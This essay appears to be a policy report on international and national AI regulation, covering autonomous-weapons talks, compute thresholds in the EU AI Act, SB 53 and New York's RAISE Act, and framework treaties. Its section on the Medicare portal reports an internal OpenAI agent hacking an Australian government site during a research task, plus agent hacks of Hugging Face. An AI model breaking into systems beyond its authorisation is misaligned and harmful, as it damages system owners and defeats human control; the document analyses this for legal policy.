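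- On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", although hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiations and for "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer required the result to be binding.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

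The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the parties will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiations on such an instrument. A government that is open to talks has not promised to accept their outcome. The figure may also include states outside the convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, 66 of them parties to the convention.

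Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry defended the compromise. The ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reprints in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Swiss also argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules.

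The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions in a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. It had told a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law.

The Swiss assessment is fair in one respect, because this mandate is for an instrument, while earlier ones were only for "elements". But the elements took three years, and any party can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

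### Why is there still no treaty?

Disagreement over the definition slowed the talks. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counted it among the main disputes, along with human control, and expected that the group might not reach consensus. The group then did, though the agreement is provisional because Türkiye accepted the description only as a working one that leaves future understandings open. But in Løvold's account of the final days, delegates fought over the words "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions" rather than over what an autonomous weapon is, so the definition does not explain the outcome in November.

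Both sides accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. It requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Most governments at the conference answered that these rules were not written with automated targeting in mind. For example, the rules do not specify how long or how widely a drone may search before the officer who launched it can no longer judge the danger to civilians. Austria, one of seven countries leading the push for a treaty, warned that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

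But this dispute explains only part of the resistance. By Thursday evening, the draft mandate had come to describe the future agreement mainly as a way to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". A state that considers existing law sufficient loses little by signing a treaty that mostly repeats it, yet Russia still refused to negotiate. Russia could reply that even a restatement might lead to stricter tests than the original law, and that it would rather not start a process with an uncertain outcome, but that is close to saying that it does not want new obligations.

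Comparing the two meetings gives the best evidence that some major powers are unwilling to be bound. In September, the United States and Russia joined a consensus on a non-binding description and set of rules. In November, they resisted a mandate to turn such rules into law. Türkiye made the same distinction openly, accepting the September text as a "technical reference" while insisting that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

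The comparison has weaknesses. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions from the September text, so the text was already easier for reluctant states to accept. The decisive November sessions were closed, and Russia's position may have had another cause, since Løvold reports that its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations. The record shows that the United States preferred voluntary norms but contains less about its reasons.

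States have military reasons to avoid binding rules. By 2018, more than thirty countries had human-supervised autonomous weapons, according to a book cited in *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025). Digi.no reports that Ukraine's armed forces believe Russia uses attack drones that operate autonomously as they near a target. Unwillingness to be bound is therefore the most convincing explanation for the November outcome, with the legal argument as a partly sincere reason for that unwillingness. The consensus rule let a few governments decide the outcome for everyone.

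The definition could become a bigger obstacle if binding negotiations begin. At present, a state can accept a broad description because it creates no obligations. In a treaty, the same words would determine which of the state's weapons the rules cover. The exclusions for armed forces similarly became harder to settle in the general treaty on terrorism.

Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. States did this with landmines in 1997, when they agreed on a ban outside the CCW. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mostly the countries that least need restricting.

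### A narrower promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China reached one agreement on military AI without having to define AI or autonomy. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed no definition because everyone knows which weapons are nuclear, and the decision to use them is a single act that each country reserves for its leaders.

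Chang proposes a similar method for military AI. He argues that a comprehensive treaty is unlikely while the great powers compete, and that states should start with targeted prohibitions on the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons. Voluntary technical standards and national laws would cover much of the rest.

Neither leader behind the Lima statement wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they gave up almost nothing by promising not to. States agreed on hijacking for a similar reason, because all of them wanted it to stop. The statement therefore does not show that narrow wording would persuade a government that wants to keep the weapon in question.

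It is also a political declaration, so it does not legally bind either country, and it provides for no inspections. Russia and the six other nuclear-armed states were not part of it. It does not cover conventional weapons, including the drones and guns under discussion in Geneva, and it does not limit the use of AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise a president on how to respond. If a president orders a strike on the advice of an AI system that mistook a flock of birds for missiles, a human has still made the decision.

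## Can narrow rules reach general-purpose AI models?

The Geneva talks concern machines built for one purpose. Many AI products instead run on a general-purpose AI model, which companies can build into many products. The same model can screen job applicants, write computer code and summarise medical records. Lawmakers can regulate each of these uses separately, as New York City did with hiring software, but a rule on hiring does not cover a model that breaks into a website while researching something else.

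Some risks also exist before anyone chooses a use for a model. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, every product built on it may have that ability, and so may the versions its developer tests in-house. The developer can correct the model once, while thousands of businesses building on it would each have to work around the fault. Schuett would deal with such models by naming dangerous capabilities, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

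### Counting operations

A compute threshold spares lawmakers from having to define dangerous AI. It relies on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the method "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". A developer can work out the figure before training starts, using a common approximation:

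operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Training takes about 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. With a model of this size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold and could use no more than about 4 trillion to stay below the EU's.

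The approximation assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total number of operations. If our model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations and fall below both thresholds.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must also run tests that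 include simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

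| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
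| Status in December 2026 | duties since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | in force since January 2026 | due to take effect in January 2027 |

Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Each of these laws still has to define the kind of model whose training counts. The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This is about as vague as the definition of an AI system, so the European Commission again used a numerical threshold. In its 2025 guidelines on these models, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

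### What the number misses

Training compute indicates a model's risk only indirectly, through the model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute a "very imperfect" one. Three developments make training compute an even worse proxy.

Suppose that each year, better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. After two years, a developer could match the model in the example with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one, but the Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk.

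**Distillation.** A developer can give a small model much of a large model's ability by training it on the large model's answers. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by a model with 400 billion parameters. The training takes 9 × 10^23 operations. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. That adds about 4 × 10^24 operations, because generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The total, 4.9 × 10^24, is still less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

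**Computation after training.** A model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason at length or make many attempts. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 million tokens while working on one problem, it uses about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of what its training took. That may be enough to find a software flaw that a quick answer would have missed. The EU and California both count fine-tuning, the further training developers do after the main run. Neither counts the computation a model uses to answer its users, or the software that lets it act as an agent by browsing the web and running code.

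A threshold can also cover too many models, because a developer can cross it by wasting computation on a mediocre one.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who questions compute as a proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. The usual reply is that a threshold should only select models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes this view, praising the EU for using compute mainly in this way and advising against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. On this view, it matters little if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, because its developer runs some tests and finds no serious danger. It is more worrying if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, since nobody may examine it further.

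The AI Act provides ways to correct both errors. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as its capabilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, although Parliament and the Council can object. California is less flexible. From 2027 its technology department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

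The filter reply is persuasive for the EU if the Commission uses its power to designate models. It is weaker for SB 53, which has no way to cover a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. But compute is easier to verify than capability. A developer can calculate it and an auditor can check it against electricity bills and hardware records, while the result of a capability test depends on who designs the test and how hard they try. A numerical threshold also makes disputes like the one over logistic regression unlikely.

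Regulators have reasons to revise the threshold in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model now takes less computation to train. But ordinary models are growing, so a low threshold covers more and more of them, which is a reason to raise it. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had crossed 10^26. Developers have since trained several models above that level.

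### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a website of the Australian government. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament:

- **19 June.** The agent tries and fails to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turns to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and hacks into it between about four and five in the morning.
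- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September.** The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

According to the email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the incident.

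This case is hard to cover with rules on particular uses, because the danger came from how the agent went about its task. No legislature would classify researching medical spending as high-risk, and OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone.

The compute thresholds would not have helped much either, even though a leading developer's model was probably above both. Thresholds determine which models a law covers, but not which incidents a developer has to report, and California's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to include this one. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the published account describes a break-in rather than such deception. The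 EU's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, and it is doubtful how far they apply to an internal version.

### Does hacking require a human hacker?

Australia already had laws against hacking, which don't mention AI. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, discusses similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and identifies two offences in the federal Criminal Code. Neither offence fits the Medicare case well.

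Section 478.1 prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the data was not restricted because the portal was open to the public. A prosecutor could answer that the internal files were never public, and that the agent reached them only by exploiting a flaw. The prosecutor would probably win that argument, but would also have to prove that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

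Section 477.2 prohibits unauthorised changes to data. The agent added a test file, but the offence requires a person who knew the change was unauthorised and was at least reckless about whether it would impair the data or access to it. The test file was small and probably didn't impair either.

The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold the intent or knowledge the law requires. Prosecutors would have to attribute that intent or knowledge to the person or company that deployed the agent, which he thinks would be "very difficult" if nobody directed or foresaw what it did.

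These offences require more than carelessness, which is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions. If an engineer had told the agent to break into the portal, the engineer would have committed an ordinary crime, using the agent as a tool. If the engineer had seen similar agents break into sites every week and carried on, a court might infer intent, because Australian law treats people as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In the actual case, the breach came a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unless internal records show that staff already expected such behaviour, a prosecutor could not easily prove more than carelessness.

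The Criminal Code offers another route, since it can attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. But this rule was written for crimes that a company's staff or representatives commit, so a prosecutor would still have to connect the break-in to something an employee did.

Privacy law does not fill the gap. It requires whoever holds personal information to secure it, and in this case the holder was the agency that was hacked. There is no evidence that OpenAI's agent saw any personal information. These laws also did not require OpenAI to report what its agent had done to someone else's computer.

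American law has a similar weakness. Most charges under the main federal hacking statute require proof of a guilty state of mind, as Mills explains in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026). A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend the statute to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also cover developers who leave out reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, what their system can do.

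### How governments responded

Experts disagreed about whether Australia should try to prosecute. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said it should, and that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

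The government instead announced new rules on 10 November. It had commissioned a review from several agencies, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, though several only ask it to "consider" or "explore" a measure.

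It plans to introduce a law in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose large penalties. AI companies would have to maintain security controls during development and after release, manage serious risks, allow independent testing, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. The duties during development matter most for a case like this one, because the agent was not a product.

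The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors do not have to show that managers wanted the bribe, and the company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Under an AI version, a court would examine OpenAI's precautions rather than anyone's intent.

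Such an offence would still need a definition of "harmful conduct". SB 53 is a useful example because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The drafters used crimes that courts already understand, much as the convention on terrorist financing uses offences from a list of earlier treaties. An Australian law could do the same for hacking by covering access that would be an offence if a person had intended it.

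California used existing law to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating the Hugging Face hack when he served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of obstructing investigations and lacking proper safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges deceptive safety claims and calls the company a "public nuisance". Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine against endangering the community, and a court can apply it without defining AI. It is unsettled whether the doctrine covers software that escapes from a test.

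### The model, its uses or the company?

GovTech's 2024 opinion article *Regulating AI Requires First Knowing Its Boundaries* argues for regulating uses of AI, because nobody can measure in the abstract whether a large model will do more harm than good, but governments can identify and penalise a harmful use such as a deceptive deepfake. It calls compute thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and raises the concern that rules on the technology itself favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply.

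The article is right that harm is easier to judge in context, and a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly all small firms. But the article's argument holds only if somebody uses the model for something harmful. In the Medicare case, the only user was a developer with a harmless request.

Rules on the model reach such cases if they also apply before release. They put the duty on the one party that can fix a fault for everybody. Their weakness is that they are triggered by the amount of computation used in training, and a model trained with little computation can still be dangerous.

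Company-level rules cover a developer's conduct across all its models. A good reason for this approach, given in the Australian review, is that developers know best what their models can do. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Ed Santow, a law and technology professor in Sydney, expects civil penalties to play a larger role than criminal charges. He compares them to workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can be a crime. Michael Duffy of Monash University supports both kinds of liability but warns that it will be hard to prove fault and to show that a harm was foreseeable. Walsh doubts that fines can deter companies this rich.

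The three approaches cover different cases. The table assumes a model rule that uses a compute threshold and applies before release, and a company rule that applies to developers with high revenue.

| Case | Rule on the use | Rule on the model | Rule on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses loans with the help of a general-purpose model | covers the bank | covers the developer's general safety duties, but not the loan | same as the model rule |
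| A large developer's agent hacks a website during a test | no regulated use | covered | covered |
| A small firm releases a distilled model that is good at hacking | covers only the people who later misuse it | below the threshold | below the revenue limit |

A legislature can combine these approaches, as existing laws do. The AI Act regulates both credit scoring, which is a use, and large models themselves. SB 53 selects developers by compute and gives those with the highest revenue extra duties. Australia has yet to decide whom its law will cover. The government refers to "frontier AI companies", and the law would need to specify which companies those are, most easily with a compute threshold or a revenue limit. Either would leave out the small firm in the last row unless the regulator could also designate a model based on its capabilities, as the European Commission can.

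## Would a framework treaty do better than separate ones?

Australia can make laws for companies that operate in Australia, but the developer whose agent broke into the Medicare portal was American. States often use treaties to deal with problems that cross borders. They could write a separate treaty for each problem with AI, as they did for terrorism, or agree on one general treaty and add the details later.

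A framework convention, such as the one on conventional weapons, is a general treaty with protocols that supply the detail. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, contrasts framework conventions with single "piecemeal" treaties. Villalobos and Maas explain that, unlike a piecemeal treaty, a framework convention provides a way to produce further agreements, usually through a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat.

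Suppose three countries, Arland, Belmark and Corvia, discuss rules on faked intimate images, medical software and large AI models. All three would accept the rules on images, but Arland rejects the other two sets. Arland could join only the rules on images whether each set were a separate treaty or a protocol to a framework convention. Under a framework, however, Arland would also have some broad duties concerning software and models, and its diplomats would have to attend meetings where the others ask why it has not gone further.

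A framework therefore does not remove the need for consent. Matz-Lück points out that protocols fall under the same law of treaties as any other agreement, so they are "not per se easier to negotiate or more flexible".

### The argument for a framework

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI that any state could join. They accept that separate treaties are often more specific and have stronger enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. But they see two dangers in relying on separate treaties for AI.

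One risk of separate treaties is that rival groups of states would write competing ones. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules light enough to preserve their lead. China might then bring together countries that felt excluded, with a treaty that puts more weight on sharing the benefits of AI. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, also warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards. A framework could include both groups by starting with vague duties on safety and on sharing benefits, and leaving the details to protocols.

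The other danger is that a detailed treaty could leave the law unchanged for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend. Villalobos and Maas connect this to the Collingridge dilemma: governments know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it is so widespread that it is hard to change. A framework treaty lets states commit early and write the detailed rules once they know more.

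The terrorism treaties partly support the worry about outdated law, since some pairs of countries are now bound by an older definition of hijacking and others by a newer one. But the newer definition is in a protocol that most parties to the original treaty have not joined, and protocols to an AI convention could spread just as slowly.

The terrorism treaties give less reason to worry about rival treaties. States wrote them without splitting into two competing systems, probably because the UN and its agencies sponsored nearly all of them. Separate AI treaties could also stay compatible if one organisation that both the United States and China accept hosted the talks.

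### How long do protocols take?

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that states may take years to agree on protocols, and they compare when several framework conventions and their follow-up agreements entered into force.

| Framework convention | Follow-up agreement | Gap between entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1992) | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change (1992) | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
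| Biological diversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1992) | Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources | 21 years |
| Ozone layer (1985) | Montreal Protocol | under 4 months |

The last figure makes the ozone treaties look faster than they were, because their parent convention took three and a half years to enter into force. Counting from the signing of the parent convention, the Montreal Protocol took almost four years to enter into force and Kyoto almost thirteen, which is still a large difference. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they could develop substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The most advanced AI models also come from a few companies, but no harmless substitute would give governments the same economic and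 military advantages.

According to Villalobos and Maas, Matz-Lück argues that states choose a framework when they are already in a political stalemate, so the protocols are bound to be difficult. This makes the long delays weaker evidence against frameworks, because separate treaties on the same subjects might have taken just as long or failed. States have been negotiating the Draft Comprehensive Convention on terrorism for thirty years, even though it does not depend on any framework.

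The talks on autonomous weapons also show that a framework can do little about a stalemate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already had the regular meetings and the procedure for adding protocols that supporters of an AI framework want, but a few governments still blocked negotiations on a binding protocol.

Vague duties can cause delay, since a government may do the minimum and present it as compliance. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes slow cuts in greenhouse gas emissions partly to the lack of concrete duties in the climate convention. They doubt that states can risk such a slow start with AI, whose harms may come sooner or be harder to repair.

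### Firm rules where states agree

One proposal is a hybrid convention, with detailed, binding rules on matters where states already agree and broad duties on everything else. Such a convention can bring the agreed rules into force quickly, but the rest might never follow. The 1989 Basel Convention, for example, regulates in detail how countries may ship hazardous waste across borders, but it left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, and by 2025 it still did not have the 20 ratifications it needed to take effect.

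Villalobos and Maas suggest several ways to make the rest more likely:

- The convention would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.
- An international body would check compliance from the start, even if its methods were basic at first.
- Countries that met the standards would get access to other members' markets or to some of the benefits of AI.

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), a review of 224 studies cited in support of economic incentives, found that the exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. This suggests that the choice between a framework and separate treaties matters less than whether breaking the rules has consequences. The record on terrorism also suggests this, since countries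 changed their financing laws under pressure from the FATF, whose standards are not a treaty.

The hybrid depends on states agreeing on some matters enough to accept binding rules. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but those are not binding, and a government can vote for them without giving anything up. They also suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, might not share human aims, or are very easy to misuse. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the countries where those companies are based would probably refuse to ban systems that can plan far ahead. A ban on AI-generated sexual images of children would be a more realistic starting point.

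### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already concluded one framework convention on AI. Its definition of an AI system caused little trouble, but the duties it imposes are weak. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) mostly requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as privacy, equality and transparency.

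Suppose a city uses a program to decide who gets housing benefit, and the program rejects a disabled tenant. Under Article 14 of the convention, the country must have measures that give her enough information to contest the decision and an effective way to complain. Article 16 requires measures to assess and reduce the risks of such programs, including testing before first use "where appropriate". But the convention does not specify how accurate the program must be or how soon the tenant must get an answer. It also does not ban any use of AI, and only requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban some uses.

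A country with good laws on discrimination and public administration may already meet most of these duties, and Villalobos and Maas consider them largely redundant with existing international rules. The duties could still be useful in a country where people cannot contest such decisions.

The convention also contains three exemptions:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions.
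- **National defence.** Defence matters are outside the convention altogether.
- **Research and development.** Systems that are not yet available for use are outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security provision as a "blanket exemption". The provision has a condition, but other countries have little chance to check whether it is met, because the reports that parties must submit cover only how they apply the convention to public authorities and companies. The research exemption is narrower. For example, an experimental agent that breaks into a live government website could expose people's records, so its developer's country could not easily argue that the test was outside the convention.

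Each party to the convention can either apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has always held that a treaty should cover private actors. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova attributes the way the convention covers them to the context in which states negotiated it.

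The declarations so far show the effect of this choice. Norway will apply the convention's duties to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, which it does not describe. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans could therefore have specific duties in Norway and perhaps only a voluntary code in Ukraine. A party can also change its declaration at any time. The EU will apply the duties to companies mainly through the AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) proposed, so the dispute over credit scoring matters here too. If a logistic regression is not AI under the Act, other EU laws would have to implement the convention's duties for it.

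The convention is not yet in force. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl; Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are.

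One ratification in two years is a slow start, although it covers a union of 27 countries. China, India and Russia have not signed. According to Villalobos and Maas, countries outside the original group can join only if all the parties agree, and many may not want to join a treaty they had little part in writing.

The convention's preamble mentions further instruments on specific issues, which a conference of the parties can consider once the convention is in force. But the convention lists no protocols and sets no deadlines. It contains the broad duties that Villalobos and Maas want in a hybrid, but not the firm rules. States have not been quick to ratify it, so vagueness alone may not be enough to get them to join.

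### Corruption and cybercrime

Two UN treaties each cover a wide subject in a single text but never define the main word in their titles.

The UN Convention against Corruption, which the General Assembly adopted in 2003, describes particular acts instead of defining corruption. States must outlaw bribing their own officials, bribing foreign officials, embezzlement by officials, laundering the proceeds of corruption, and obstructing justice. They need only consider outlawing several others, such as bribery between private companies and "illicit enrichment", a large increase in an official's wealth that the official cannot reasonably explain.

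The UN Convention against Corruption lists offences without defining corruption, which let negotiators finish in under two years, about as long as the hijacking convention took. When states disagreed about an act, they could make the offence optional instead of arguing about whether it was corruption. Negotiators on the general terrorism treaty can't do this, because they disagree about whom to exempt from an offence that every state would have to adopt.

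The corruption convention has done better than the terrorism treaties in several respects. About 190 parties have joined it, and it covers in one text what might otherwise have taken half a dozen treaties. It requires governments to take preventive measures and help return stolen money. Its conference of the parties set up a system in which two other countries review each party's laws. None of the sectoral terrorism conventions has a comparable system.

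The corruption convention's duty to prosecute is weaker, however. If Corvia refuses to extradite a hijacker for any reason, the Hague Convention requires it to send the case to its prosecutors. The corruption convention imposes that duty only when Corvia refuses because the suspect is one of its own citizens. The corruption convention's reviews are also gentler than the FATF's, since a government can keep the full report secret and there is no grey list. It is hard to establish whether the convention has reduced corruption, partly because researchers have so few countries outside it to compare with its members.

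The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, also names acts, including breaking into computer systems, interfering with data, online fraud and grooming children. Russia had wanted a much longer list, including extremism, while Western countries preferred a short one. They compromised on a fairly short list and a plan to negotiate a protocol that could add offences. This resembles the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

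The convention's rules on evidence cover far more than the crimes it lists. States must cooperate in collecting electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Suppose Arland punishes insulting its president with five years in prison, and an Arlandish journalist who insults the president in an article keeps her email on a server in Corvia. Arland can ask Corvia for the messages, although few people would call her article a cybercrime. Corvia may refuse because the insult is not a crime there, or because it believes Arland is persecuting her for her opinions, but a government friendly to Arland could hand over the messages.

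Resolution 1373 created a similar problem by relying on each country's idea of terrorism. In the cybercrime convention, however, the problem comes from letting each government widen the treaty's reach by raising its own penalties. The missing definition of "cybercrime" isn't the cause, because no duty depends on that word alone. Drafters of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they required help with, say, every offence that a country's own law calls misuse of AI.

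The cybercrime convention also shows how a list of acts can fall behind. It makes sharing intimate images without consent an offence, but describes an intimate image as a recording that was private when someone made it. A faked nude fits this description badly because the private scene never took place. States may limit the offence on sexual images of children to images of existing people, which could leave out a wholly invented child. The offence of illegal access requires intent, so it would not easily cover the Medicare breach.

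### Adding to a list without reopening the treaty

States can update a treaty more easily if they put the parts most likely to change in an annex. Koivurova and Pölönen, in *Transboundary environmental impact assessment*, describe such built-in amendment procedures as an alternative to starting with a framework and adding protocols. The 1985 ozone convention (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989) combines the two by letting the conference of the parties adopt both new annexes and new protocols.

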